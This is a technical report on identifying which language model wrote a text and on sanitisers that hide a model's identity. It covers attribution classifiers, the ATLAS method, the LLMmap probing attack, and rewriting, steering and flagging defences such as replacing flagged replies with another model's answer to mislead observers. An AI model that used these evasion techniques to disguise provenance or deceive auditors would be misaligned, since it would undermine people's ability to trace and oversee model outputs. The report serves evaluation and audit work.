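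A tester can isolate the effect of new prompts by comparing two classifiers on the same test texts, one trained on answers to the same prompt collection and one trained on answers to another. Sun and colleagues published results that allow this comparison for four collections. On answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, a classifier trained on WildChat scored 95.7% and one trained on UltraChat scored 92.4%. Across all the possible comparisons, unfamiliar prompts lowered the score by 0.6 to 3.7 points.

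Comparing one classifier's accuracy across test sets would be misleading. The UltraChat classifier was more accurate on answers to the Cosmopedia collection (98.9%) than on answers to UltraChat itself (96.3%), because Cosmopedia answers were easier for every classifier.

A new genre can lower a classifier's score far more. On OpenTuringBench, the Sun-type classifier was trained on news and scored 89.90% on news but 41.11% on essays. Ko and colleagues' own benchmark, MAABench, has training texts from four genres. The same kind of classifier fell only from 99.56% to 95.04% there when tested on patent abstracts and forum questions. The greater variety of training texts is a plausible reason for the smaller drop, though the two benchmarks also use different models.

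Decoding settings also affect classifier accuracy, though they are hard to infer from a text. Raising the temperature to 0.7 and 1.0 on OpenTuringBench lowered the Sun-type classifier's accuracy from 89.90% to 70.16%.

### Other languages

Classifiers can also identify models from text in other languages. Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate their prompts into Persian and Chinese, then collected new answers from the same eight models. A classifier trained and tested within one language scored 86.40% in Persian and 83.62% in Chinese. At P2*, the scores were 66.53% and 67.27%, compared with 55.87% in English.

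Classifiers are much less accurate in a language they weren't trained on. The researchers tested all six directions between the three languages, leaving out the word and character counts, which depend heavily on language and script. Accuracy averaged 33.36% on intact text and 23.08% at P2*, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Leaving out the counts explains only part of the drop, since embeddings alone gave 66% to 70% within a language but averaged 30.58% across languages.

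Much of what carries over between languages seems to be layout and punctuation. A model that often uses bold headings in English probably uses them in Persian too. Full paraphrasing, which keeps most of the layout, left average accuracy across languages almost unchanged at 33.88%, whereas T3 lowered it to 24.10%. The stylometric features transferred poorly, but the researchers tagged parts of speech in all three languages with software trained on English, so this is weak evidence about whether style itself carries over.

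*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) covers news articles in 18 languages, written by seven older models and by people. Results are given as *macro-F1*, a score from 0 to 1. It combines the share of a candidate's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that candidate that are right, averaged over all candidates. The best classifier scored 0.93 after training on all 18 languages. The best scores after training on one language were 0.43 for English, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.68 for Russian. Training on a mixture of the three, with the same total amount of text, gave 0.72.

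La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian works well as a training language because its many word endings push a classifier towards deeper patterns. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, like Russian. But that doesn't explain why training on Russian alone also gave the best results for Hungarian, Greek, Arabic and Chinese.

Training on Russian transferred poorly to other languages in a study of much longer texts. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, collected 928 books by five models in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network, on 10 to 30 books per model. After training on Italian, it had a macro-F1 of 0.98 on Spanish books and 0.81 on Chinese ones. After training on Russian, it averaged only 0.41 on the other five languages. Small differences between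 language pairs mean little because there are at most 61 test books per language, but the gap for Russian is large.

Greco and colleagues also report that classifiers based on word and character counts score close to zero when trained on one language and tested on another. For some language pairs, the score is low because the classifier must decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Without the threshold, a classifier trained on Italian books scored 0.96 on both English and Spanish books and 0.90 on Russian ones, but only 0.18 on Chinese. Some of its features replace every letter with a placeholder and keep the punctuation and spacing, which may be why it works in another alphabet.

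### Later versions, and a method that copes better with them

Companies release new models every few months, so an observer may have to attribute text from a version that didn't exist when they trained the classifier. MAABench, which Ko and colleagues released in October 2026, measures how well classifiers do this. The training texts come from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one version each of Mistral Small and Llama 3. The test adds texts from three later versions in each family, such as Claude Opus 5. The classifier only has to name the family, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

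| Test texts | Sun-type classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same genres, same versions | 99.56% | 99.72% |
| New genres, same versions | 95.04% | 97.97% |
| Same genres, later versions | 71.98% | 84.30% |
| New genres, later versions | 65.27% | 74.27% |

These tests keep the classifier fixed, so they measure how fast it goes out of date, not whether newer models have weaker fingerprints. Retraining it on the later versions might well recover most of the loss, but Ko and colleagues do not report that experiment.

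ATLAS is their own method. An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the candidates in its training texts, which may be a few habits that disappear in the next version. ATLAS learns to predict each family's writing as a whole and then checks which family's writing the new text most resembles:

1. The researchers take an open language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and leave its weights unchanged. For each family they train a small add-on, consisting of a LoRA update and a learned prefix, to predict the next token in that family's texts. This gives one likelihood model per family.
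2. They run the text in question through every likelihood model. The model for family $k$ gives the token at position $t$ a probability $p_k(y_t)$, based on the tokens before it.
3. At each token they compare family $k$ with every other family $j$, and clip each ratio so that it can't exceed 1:

$$r_{k,t}=\prod_{j\ne k}\min\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\,1\right)^{1/T}$$

4. They average these scores over all the tokens, and over $T=1,2,4,8$, where a larger $T$ makes the penalties milder. The family with the highest average is the prediction.

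Clipping matters when one token is very unusual. Suppose a text has five tokens and could come from family A or family B. A's model gives four of the tokens a probability of 0.4 each, and B's model gives them 0.2 each. The fifth token is an odd name, and A's model gives it 0.001 while B's gives it 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities favours B by a factor of about 6, entirely because of the name. With clipping and $T=1$, A scores 1 on four tokens and 0.01 on the name, an average of 0.80, while B scores 0.5 on four tokens and 1 on the name, an average of 0.60. Averaging over all four values of $T$ gives 0.85 for A and 0.79 for B, so ATLAS chooses A.

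With 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy on later versions from 78.24% to 82.79%. The Sun-type classifier scored 66.03% with the same amount of text, so most of the improvement over it comes from the likelihood models rather than the clipping.

ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the texts from later Gemini versions to Claude, and 52.5% when the genre was also new, but it recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts. An attribution to Claude is therefore weaker evidence than the method's average accuracy suggests, at least for text from recent models.

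Ko and colleagues report no test of ATLAS on cropped text or on text that a different model had paraphrased. The closest test is the OpenTuringBench one in which models rewrote their own articles. The good results on later model versions are therefore not evidence that ATLAS would work on edited text.

### When the true author is not a candidate

All these classifiers assume that one of the candidates wrote the text, which is called a *closed-set assumption*. A typical classifier scores each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, using the same formula that a language model uses for tokens. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If candidates A and B score 5 and 0, A gets 99.3%, and it gets the same probability if they score −100 and −105. A high probability for A means that A fits much better than B, but A may still be a poor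 match.

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer, leaving out each of six models in turn. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The one trained without DeepSeek attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, an open model trained on a large amount of machine-written text, and the one trained without ChatGPT attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. Sun and colleagues use these figures to measure how similar the models are. For an observer trying to identify the source of a text, they are consistent errors, so collecting more text from the same source would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

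Ko and colleagues tested a way to detect text from models that ATLAS wasn't trained on. They trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini only, and rejected a text if none of the three likelihood models predicted it better than the original Qwen model did. This method rejected 68.2% of texts from Falcon3 7B and 74.6% of those from Granite 3.0 8B, two models with no reported distillation from the three families. But it rejected only 0.2% of texts from Grok 4.7, and attributed 92.2% of Grok's texts to GPT.

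A model distilled from one of the candidates is especially likely to cause errors, because its text can be mistaken for its teacher's. For six public student models with known teachers, this version of ATLAS attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the teacher's family. The same tendency is useful for tracing distillation.

The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot passed Kimi users' requests to Claude. Ko and colleagues obtained texts from Kimi K2.6 through DeepInfra, a separate hosting company, so Kimi presumably wrote them. ATLAS still attributed 85.2% of them to Claude. A match with Claude therefore can't by itself show that Claude wrote a reply. The observer would also need known samples from Kimi to include it as a candidate.

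The usual remedy is a confidence threshold. A tester can check it by leaving out each candidate in turn and counting how often the classifier gives no answer. In the MultiGhostBench study, XLM-RoBERTa often failed this check. With the larger training sets, its score averaged 0.48 lower for books by unseen models than for books by known ones. In three of the six languages, more training data made it worse on unseen models, perhaps because it became overconfident.

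Stricter thresholds can lower a classifier's score on text by models it knows. The Italian classifier based on word and character counts correctly declined to attribute any book by an unseen model, but the same threshold lowered its score on books by known models from 1.00 to 0.90. In the other five languages, the threshold reduced its score to zero. These included English and Spanish, where it would otherwise have named the right model for nearly every book.

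## Sanitising a model's outputs: procedures and results

A tester can damage a text as much as the experiment requires, but a provider that wants to hide its model must keep the answers usable for customers. Its sanitiser therefore has to remove traces of the model while keeping each answer correct and readable, without delaying it too much.

### The options, from light to heavy

| Option | What it removes | What it costs | Measured effect on attribution |
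|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formatting rules | Headings, bold type, lists | Easy scanning, tables | Sun and colleagues: 97.1% to 95.1%, with punctuation also gone |
| Surface normalisation | Capitals, punctuation and symbols as well | Readability | Modarres and colleagues: 81.4% to 67.0%, including the effect of cropping |
| Altering only suspicious answers | Telltale replies to probing questions | Wrong or missing replies for some innocent users | None on ordinary answers, which stay as they are |
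| Rewriting every answer with a second model | Much of the wording, some of the structure | Time, money, new errors | Sun and colleagues: about 97% to 91.4% |
| Short or structured answers only | Most of the text | Explanation and detail | Sun and colleagues: 96.3% to 93.0% with a 100-word limit |

Formatting rules take little compute and add almost no delay, but a careless rule can change what an answer says. Markdown uses asterisks for italics, so a program that deletes Markdown markers may turn the product `3*4*5` into 345. Removing indentation can stop a Python program from running. Surface normalisation is worse, because it deletes every minus sign and decimal point, which turns −3.5 into 35. A provider could avoid these errors by leaving code and formulas alone, but those parts would keep any traces they contain.

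The 91.4% figure for rewriting comes from retrained classifiers. Fixed classifiers do much worse on rewritten text. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they identified the source of 85.9% of summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT before rewriting, but misidentified the source of roughly 61% to 75% of texts rewritten with published methods.

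Structured answers are the only option with a mathematical guarantee. The earlier formula for the best accuracy from an answer's first word also works for a complete reply $w$. With $K$ equally likely models and only $m$ possible replies,

$$\text{best accuracy}=\frac1K\sum_{w}\max_k p_k(w)\le\frac mK$$

because no model can give a reply more than 100% of the time. If a service answers only "yes" or "no" and eight models could be behind it, an observer with one reply can be right at most 25% of the time. Three replies allow eight combinations, which raises the limit to 100%, so the guarantee weakens as replies accumulate.

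The guarantee also no longer holds if the form has a free-text field. Ko and colleagues' classifiers identified the source of short, plain prose more than 99% of the time, so a length limit alone gives little protection.

### Altering only suspicious answers

A provider can change only the answers that look like replies to an investigator's questions. Pasquini and colleagues tested such a defence against their own LLMmap. It scans the model's answers, which they found more effective than scanning the incoming questions. It flags an answer that mentions the model's name or vendor, or that contains a stock refusal such as "I'm not able to fulfill". These replies tend to come from two of LLMmap's most effective kinds of question, those that ask what the model is and those that its safety training leads it to refuse.

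The defence replaces each flagged answer either with "I cannot answer that" or with a reply to the same question from a model chosen at random from the 42 in the study. Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model's reply worked better because it gives the observer false evidence rather than no evidence.

The protection worked only against the expected questions. When the researchers replaced those two kinds with others, accuracy returned to about its original level. They also tried three sets of 30 everyday prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of tasks such as summarising a paragraph or finding synonyms. A provider can't block such prompts without also blocking ordinary customer requests. LLMmap needed more of these prompts than of its specialised questions, but still reached about 90% accuracy.

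Flagging also affects people who aren't investigating anything. If the hidden model is Google's Gemma, a rule that matches the vendor's name will flag an answer about sharing a file in Google Docs. Replacing a refusal with another model's reply is also risky, because the other model may comply with a request that the original rightly refused.

This defence does nothing against passive inference, because the observer will usually have answers that never triggered the filter.

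### Filters against nonsense prompts

Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, use a different kind of probe to help a developer check whether a service runs on a copy of the developer's model. They search for strings of unlikely tokens, unreadable to a person, that reliably draw one particular reply from the model. Fine-tuned copies tend to give the same reply, because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles common text. The method uses the model's existing behaviour rather than a planted mark.

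The researchers tested two instructions that a suspicious service might add to its prompts. One asked the model to be sensible, and the other told it to refuse if its answer might be nonsense. They also considered a check in which a model judges whether a reply looks abnormal. The fingerprints largely survived this filtering.

None of these filters rewrote the reply, so the result is weak evidence about sanitisers that do. RAFP checks for a particular reply, and a rewriter could defeat it by changing a few words, even if the model's general style remained recognisable. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that post-processing can suppress their fingerprints without making the service worse.

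They also tested a filter on incoming prompts. It measured each prompt's *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, and rejected anything above the 95th percentile of 1,000 natural prompts. By design, this rejects about 5% of natural prompts. The filter rejected all of the original fingerprint prompts for Llama 2 7B.

The researchers then searched for new prompts while penalising high perplexity. With a small penalty, the filter rejected only 20% of them. In a separate test, the prompts drew the expected reply 90% of the time from the original model and 80% of the time from a fine-tuned copy. These percentages are rough, since the main experiments used only ten fingerprints per model. But they show that the filter shares a weakness with the defence against LLMmap, because both depend on the defender knowing what the probes look like.

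### Rewriting every answer: the Oak Ridge filter

A sanitiser that rewrites everything doesn't have to detect probes. *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025) tests one on nine open models with 1.5 to 10.7 billion parameters, including three versions of Mistral 7B. Without the sanitiser, LLMmap identified the right model in 178 of 180 trials, 20 per model. Both errors involved the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2.

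The researchers then had a second model rewrite each answer before LLMmap received it. For each run of LLMmap, they drew this filter model at random from the other eight models. The filter model received the original question, the answer and an instruction to disguise the source. They tried seven instructions, each 20 times per model.

| Instruction to the filter | Right model identified | Filter model identified instead | Average cosine similarity | Score |
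|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: detailed rules, with misleading substitutes for identifying details | 31.1% | 17.2% | 0.968 | 0.828 |
| 2: change only what could identify the model | 47.4% | 15.2% | 0.968 | 0.747 |
| 3: anonymise, but keep the sentence structure | 36.6% | 18.8% | 0.944 | 0.789 |
| 4: remove identifying details, keep the style similar | 36.6% | 17.2% | 0.955 | 0.794 |
| 5: edit unique phrasing and facts lightly | 30.5% | 20.0% | 0.960 | 0.828 |
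| 6: disguise the answer as part of a simulated attack | 24.4% | 17.2% | 0.956 | 0.856 |
| 7: reword, but keep meaning and tone | 31.1% | 17.7% | 0.958 | 0.824 |

The paper does not state how many candidate models LLMmap was choosing among. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time if the candidates were these nine models, or 2.4% of the time if they were LLMmap's usual 42.

Under the nine-model assumption, instruction 6 left about 15% of LLMmap's advantage over guessing, and instruction 2 left about 41%. That difference is much too large to be sampling error, but the order of the better instructions is less certain because each rate has a standard error of more than three points. Instruction 6 may also look slightly better than it is because it was the best of seven. After filtering, identification rates ranged from 5% to 45% across models.

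With instruction 6, LLMmap wrongly identified the filter model as the source in 17.2% of trials. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the eight other models, the figure would have been about 9.5%. The filter therefore seems to have added some of its own style, as rewriters in other studies did. Choosing a new filter model for each run prevents this style from always leading to the same wrong answer.

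Kurian and colleagues warn that repeating the test may reveal a pattern. With instruction 6, the right model was named in 24.4% of trials, while the eight wrong ones averaged 9.5% each. Over many trials, the right model could therefore still be named most often.

They also tested the filter with another set of three questions, which a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) had chosen from a pool of 50. On unfiltered answers, these questions identified the model in 169 of 180 trials, compared with 148 for three questions chosen at random. With the filter on, LLMmap made between 5 and 15 errors in 20 trials per model, so it was still right three-quarters of the time for some models. The protection evidently depends on the questions as well as the filter.

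These results are even less informative about passive inference. A filter can remove much of LLMmap's evidence by replacing one invented training-set size with another. But an answer about storing tomatoes, for example, contains no such detail, so the filter would have to change ordinary wording and structure. Kurian and colleagues also do not report retraining LLMmap on filtered answers.

### What the score hides

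The score in the last column gives equal weight to similarity and to failed identification. For instruction 6 it is

$$0.5\times0.956+0.5\times(1-0.244)=0.856$$

Although the score weights similarity and identification equally, the identification rate almost entirely determines the ranking, because similarity barely varied between instructions. The difference between the highest and lowest similarity changes the score by only 0.012, while the difference in identification rates changes it by 0.115.

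The score can also reward a useless filter. Leaving every answer unaltered would score about 0.51, because similarity would be perfect but LLMmap would identify the model correctly 98.9% of the time. A filter that replaced every answer with the same irrelevant sentence would score 0.59 if the average similarity were 0.3 and LLMmap's accuracy fell to chance among nine models. A provider would do better to set a minimum standard for answer quality and compare only the filters that meet it.

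An average similarity of 0.956 can hide serious failures. Every answer might score close to 0.956, or 95% of answers might score 0.98 and the remaining 5% score 0.50. In the second case, some customers would receive bad answers despite the high average.

### Why embedding similarity is a weak test of meaning

*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

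The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject, so two answers on the same subject can be very similar even if they disagree. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" differ by a single character, so their embeddings are likely to be close. A filter that changed one dose to the other could still keep a high score.

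In the earlier example, two models' different answers about cheese had the invented embeddings (10.2, 3.1) and (9.8, 2.9), whose similarity is more than 0.9999. A similarity like 0.956 is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the similarity between two models' independent answers to the same question.

The goals of obscuring the source and preserving the embedding also conflict. An embedding carries part of the fingerprint, so a filter that keeps it almost unchanged may also keep that part. Instruction 1 in the Oak Ridge study asked the filter to preserve "vector embedding proximity" while obscuring the source.

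Yuan and colleagues use two stricter measures, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which assess whether a rewritten summary agrees with the original document and whether the document supports the summary's claims. These measures can also make mistakes, so a provider should separately compare names, numbers, units and negations before and after rewriting. For code, the provider can run the same tests on both versions.

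Kurian and colleagues also used a third model to judge whether the filter had preserved meaning and style. Its scores were inconsistent, it slowed the system considerably, and they found that it revealed little that cosine similarity did not. They suggest rewriting an answer again whenever its similarity to the original falls below a threshold. That would catch large changes in meaning, but probably not a wrong dose.

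### Light paraphrasing and strong rewriting

How much a rewriter removes depends on what it is able and allowed to change. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) addresses a related problem, how to make a model's answers less useful to competitors who train student models on them. It changes the style of the model's worked solutions, using four styles: terse informal notes, a digression into an unrelated subject, a false start followed by a correction, and dense jargon.

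Their method, called *activation steering*, changes the model's internal state while it writes. For each style, the researchers subtract the average activations for ordinary answers from those for answers in that style. They scale the difference to a length of 1, which gives a direction $\hat v$, and then add a small push in that direction:

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\alpha\lVert x_t\rVert\hat v$$

Here $x_t$ is the model's internal state at token $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, so each push was 3% to 10% as long as the state. Of four student models trained on these solutions to GSM8K problems, three lost roughly 9% to 11% in accuracy and the strongest lost about 6% to 7%.

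The researchers then considered a competitor who cleans the solutions before training on them. DIPPER, a paraphraser that replaces words and reorders sentences, left the students' accuracy low. A stronger rewriter, Qwen2.5 14B, made the solutions easy to learn from again. They told it to keep every calculation, remove irrelevant passages and use one plain tone. Light paraphrasing did not remove the digressions and false starts that the stronger rewriter could identify and cut.

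This suggests that a provider can't remove a model's habits of organising answers by replacing words. But the experiment measured students' accuracy, not whether the text could be attributed to its source, and a text can be easy to learn from and still be traceable. In the published examples, the strong rewriter cleaned four solutions to one problem about a restaurant bill. Afterwards, one was plain prose, one was a numbered list with bullet points, one was a bulleted list, and one used algebraic symbols, so an observer might still tell the original styles apart.

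A provider that controls its model's internals could instead steer the model towards a neutral style as it writes. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not test whether this would hide the model's identity. They intended their method for selected users only, which is risky with an imperfect detector. When they simulated one, the student models' accuracy fell clearly only when at least 75% of their training solutions had an altered style.

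### Training a sanitiser to separate content from style

A network can be trained specifically to hide a text's source, whereas a general-purpose rewriter is only instructed to do so. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, DiSan, designed to let organisations exchange documents without revealing private details or house style.

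DiSan encodes a text as two streams of numbers. The "role" stream is meant to carry facts needed for the task, and the "style" stream whatever is peculiar to the source. One part of the training penalises overlap between their averages, $\bar z_r$ and $\bar z_s$:

$$L_{\text{orth}}=\cos^2(\bar z_r,\bar z_s)$$

The penalty is zero when the averages are at right angles. Training also includes a classifier that predicts the source from the role stream, and the network learns to make it fail. A decoder then writes the sanitised text from both streams, because the style stream helps make the text fluent. The text can therefore still reveal its source even when the network separates the streams cleanly, so the text itself has to be tested.

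One test used 500 emails from each of seven Enron employees. A word-count classifier identified the author of the original emails with an F1 score of 0.825, compared with 0.143 for guessing. Masking names and other identifiers lowered the score only to 0.672, while DiSan lowered it to 0.221. DiSan also lowered the score of a classifier using neural embeddings from 0.691 to 0.203. These results are promising for hiding a writer's style, but none of these tests used language models as sources, and a model's fingerprint may behave differently.

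The other test used synthetic financial documents from seven simulated organisations, and DiSan barely helped. The classifier's score stayed at about 0.90, mainly because each organisation held different types of document. Removing style can't hide the source of a text when the content is enough to identify it. The same limit could apply to a language model that regularly makes different recommendations from other models.

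StyleRemix, a rival method, made attribution easier when it gave each author a separate target style. The word-count classifier's score rose from 0.825 to 0.970 because the new styles identified the authors. When StyleRemix gave every author the same target style, the score fell by 11.5%. A provider with several models behind one service should therefore rewrite all their outputs towards the same style.

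### What sanitising costs

Liu and colleagues also measured how sanitising documents affected a system that searches them to answer questions. They compared DiSan with paraphrasing by three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Treatment of the documents | Word overlap with reference answers (F1) | Answer's content words found in the retrieved text | Correct passages among the top three results |
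|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 86.1% | 75.2% |
| Paraphrasing, range of three models | 0.473–0.541 | 77.1–79.4% | 64.6–67.0% |
| DiSan | 0.563 | 83.2% | 73.4% |

Paraphrasing made the answers and the search results worse. Part of the drop in word overlap is harmless, since a correct paraphrase uses different words. The drop in search quality is harder to dismiss, because a user may never see the passage that contains the answer. These measures can also miss errors. For example, an answer that leaves out the word "not" can share nearly all its words with the text it contradicts.

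Steering can introduce factual errors too. In one of Ngo and Chattopadhyay's examples, someone earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. Under stronger steering, the model rounded five-sixths of an hour to 0.83, so it answered $9.96.

Checking final answers doesn't catch all the damage. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested DOGe, a rival defence that fine-tunes the model. Many of its answers began well and then broke down into repetition, which a reader would have noticed at once. A student model trained on them still scored 91%.

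Kurian and colleagues found that their filter often changed an answer's structure and lost its exact wording. These changes may do little harm in casual conversation, but a lawyer who asks for a quotation needs the exact words, and a program that expects a table in a fixed format may fail if the format changes.

Rewriting every answer also takes time. Ngo and Chattopadhyay measured 26.7 tokens per second for an unaltered 12-billion-parameter model, which would produce a 400-token answer in about 15 seconds. If an equally fast model rewrites it at the same length, the total is about 30 seconds. Most chat services display words as the model produces them, but if the rewriter needs the complete answer first, the user sees nothing for the first 15 seconds. A smaller rewriter would be faster, as Kurian and colleagues suggest, but might make more mistakes.

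Steering adds much less time than rewriting because the model writes each answer only once. On the same software, the model's speed per token was practically unchanged. In a test of 20 mathematics problems on slower software, the total time rose by 18%, from 200 to 236 seconds, partly because the steered answers were longer. But a company that rents its model through another firm's service usually can't change the model's internal state, so it has to rewrite the finished text, which adds delay and can introduce errors.

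## Judging whether a sanitiser blocks the inference

A low identification rate shows that one classifier did poorly when trained in one way and given a certain amount of text. A sanitiser *blocks* an inference only if the inference also fails for observers who study the sanitiser first or collect hundreds of replies.

### What "blocked" should mean

A sanitiser blocks the inference of a model property if an adaptive observer, given a stated number of outputs, can infer the property no better than chance, and the sanitised answers still meet a stated standard of quality. An *adaptive observer* trains on sanitised examples, knowing that the provider uses a sanitiser.

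No experiment can show that accuracy is exactly at chance, so the tester has to choose a limit slightly above it and show that accuracy lies below that limit. If $a$ is the measured accuracy on $n$ independent answers, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$a+1.645\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Suppose a classifier guesses which of two models wrote each of 100 sanitised answers and gets 50 right. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its accuracy is 58%, so the test can't rule out a useful signal. Lowering that bound to 52% would take about 1,700 answers, even if the classifier still got half of them right. A report that accuracy "did not differ significantly from chance" is therefore weak evidence of protection, because small tests are the most likely to produce that result.

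### A checklist

1. Name the property, the candidate models and the kind of text, and decide whether the observer can choose the prompts. Fix the number of outputs the observer may have and the highest accuracy that still counts as blocked.
2. Check that accuracy on unsanitised text is well above chance.
3. Set the quality standard before looking at any identification rates, and compare sanitised answers with the originals. Finding no altered fact in 1,000 answers still leaves room for an error rate of about 0.3%.
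4. Send the same prompts to every candidate and run all the answers through the complete sanitiser, including any random choices it makes. Split the results by prompt.
5. Train several kinds of classifier on the sanitised text, using increasing amounts of it. Choose the best one on answers that play no part in the final test.
6. Test that classifier on sanitised answers to new prompts. Report the accuracy for each candidate, because a good average can hide one model that remains easy to recognise.
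7. Combine outputs from the same source, up to the number fixed in step 1, and test again.
8. Compare the upper confidence limit with the limit from step 1. Repeat the procedure whenever the provider changes a model or the sanitiser.

One classifier that clearly beats the limit refutes the claim. If none does, the tester should report the conditions with the result, for example that observers with 50 replies and 10,000 sanitised training examples per model were at most 53% accurate.

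### Training the observer on sanitised text

The Oak Ridge filter, with its best instruction, cut LLMmap's identification rate to 24.4%, but Sun and colleagues identified the source of 91.4% of paraphrased chat answers. These results seem to conflict, because a language model rewrote every answer in both cases.

The classifiers were trained on different text. Kurian and colleagues ran LLMmap's existing classifier on the filtered replies, while Sun and colleagues trained a new one on paraphrases.

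This probably causes much of the gap, since adding rewritten examples to the training text nearly doubled the accuracy of Armstrong's classifier on paraphrases. But the filter and paraphrase experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Oak Ridge filter | Sun and colleagues' paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's training text | Unfiltered replies | Paraphrased answers |
| Source models | Nine open models, including three versions of Mistral 7B | Five chat models from different companies |
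| Evidence for each decision | Replies to a set of probing questions | One ordinary answer |
| Rewriter | One of eight models, drawn at random for each run | GPT-4o mini |
| Rewriter's task | Disguise the source | Keep the meaning |
| Decisions tested | 180 per instruction | About 5,000 |

The instruction to disguise the source, the random choice of rewriter and the closely related candidates probably all made LLMmap's task harder. Having several replies for each decision should have made it easier. The two published figures aren't enough to work out how much each difference contributed.

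A controlled comparison would have been practical. Kurian and colleagues had already collected about 33,000 pairs of questions and replies from the nine models, and they repeatedly reset and retrained LLMmap's classifier, for up to 30 passes over the data, while searching for good questions. Someone could filter those replies, train one copy of the classifier on the originals and another on the filtered versions, and test both on the same new filtered replies. The second copy's accuracy would measure the protection, and the gap between the two would show how much of the apparent protection came from training on unfiltered text.

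*AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting models from their internal attention patterns, includes a similar test of LLMmap. The researchers had a small model rewrite suspect models' answers in three ways, then compared the LLMmap fingerprints with clean ones. They conclude that text-based fingerprints are vulnerable to rewriting. Their comparison measures how far rewriting moves a fingerprint, but two models' fingerprints can both move a long way and still be distinct from each other. An adaptive auditor would also rewrite the reference models' answers before comparing fingerprints.

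Security engineers normally assume that an adversary will learn how a defence works. It is sensible to assume the same about a provider's choice of rewriter, since former staff or leaked prompts could reveal it. The observer may not need the details, because Armstrong's classifier also worked well on kinds of rewriting that were missing from its training text. If the sanitiser chooses among eight rewriters at random, the observer can train on text from all eight.

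### Combining many outputs

Modarres and colleagues could tell Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B with only 54.69% accuracy after full paraphrasing and surface normalisation. That accuracy is almost useless for a single reply. But suppose an observer has $k$ replies, knows they all come from the same model, and chooses the model the classifier predicts most often. Assume for now that the classifier's errors are independent and equally likely for either model.

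If each prediction is right with probability $p$, the number of right predictions averages $kp$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{kp(1-p)}$. The majority is right when that number exceeds $k/2$, which happens with probability

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(p-\frac12)\sqrt k}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ again converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For 95% accuracy the expression in brackets has to be 1.645. With $p=0.5469$, the square root of $p(1-p)$ is 0.4978, so

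$$k=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.4978}{0.0469}\right)^2\approx305$$

| Replies | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 68% |
| 101 | 83% |
| 305 | 95% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A teacher with one essay will never have 305 replies, but a customer with access to the service can collect them easily.

The classifier may misattribute one model's replies more often than the other's. Suppose it recognises 60% of the smaller model's replies and 49.38% of the larger one's, which still averages 54.69%. It then attributes 50.62% of the larger model's replies to the smaller one, so with enough replies a majority vote will nearly always misidentify the larger model. The observer can correct this by using labelled samples to move the threshold from 50% to about 55.3%, halfway between 50.62% and 60%. The gap between those two rates is the same as in the symmetrical case, so the observer still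 needs roughly 300 replies.

Counting votes also discards the confidence of each prediction. An average accuracy of about 54.7% could mean that every reply is slightly revealing, or that the classifier can identify the model with 97% accuracy from 10% of replies while the rest carry no information. In the second case, an observer who can recognise the revealing replies needs only about 30 replies for 95% accuracy, because a batch of that size will usually contain at least one revealing reply. A tester should therefore combine the classifier's probabilities as well as count its votes.

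Dependence between errors works in the observer's disfavour. If any two predictions about the same source have a correlation of $r$, then $k$ replies carry about as much evidence as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 305 replies are worth about 76, and no number of replies is worth more than 100. Accuracy would then level off at around 83%. This could happen if all the replies concern one narrow subject on which the larger model happens to write like the smaller one. Collecting replies on varied subjects weakens the dependence, so a tester who pools replies to nearly identical prompts will underestimate what a careful observer can do.

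The provider may also split requests among several models, in which case a single label for the whole batch is wrong however much text the observer has.

Random changes by the sanitiser protect less against inference from a large batch of replies than from a single reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests its active fingerprinting method against random noise in the model's token scores. The fingerprint stayed very similar. The researchers attribute this partly to averaging over many queries, which tends to cancel out noise with a mean of zero.

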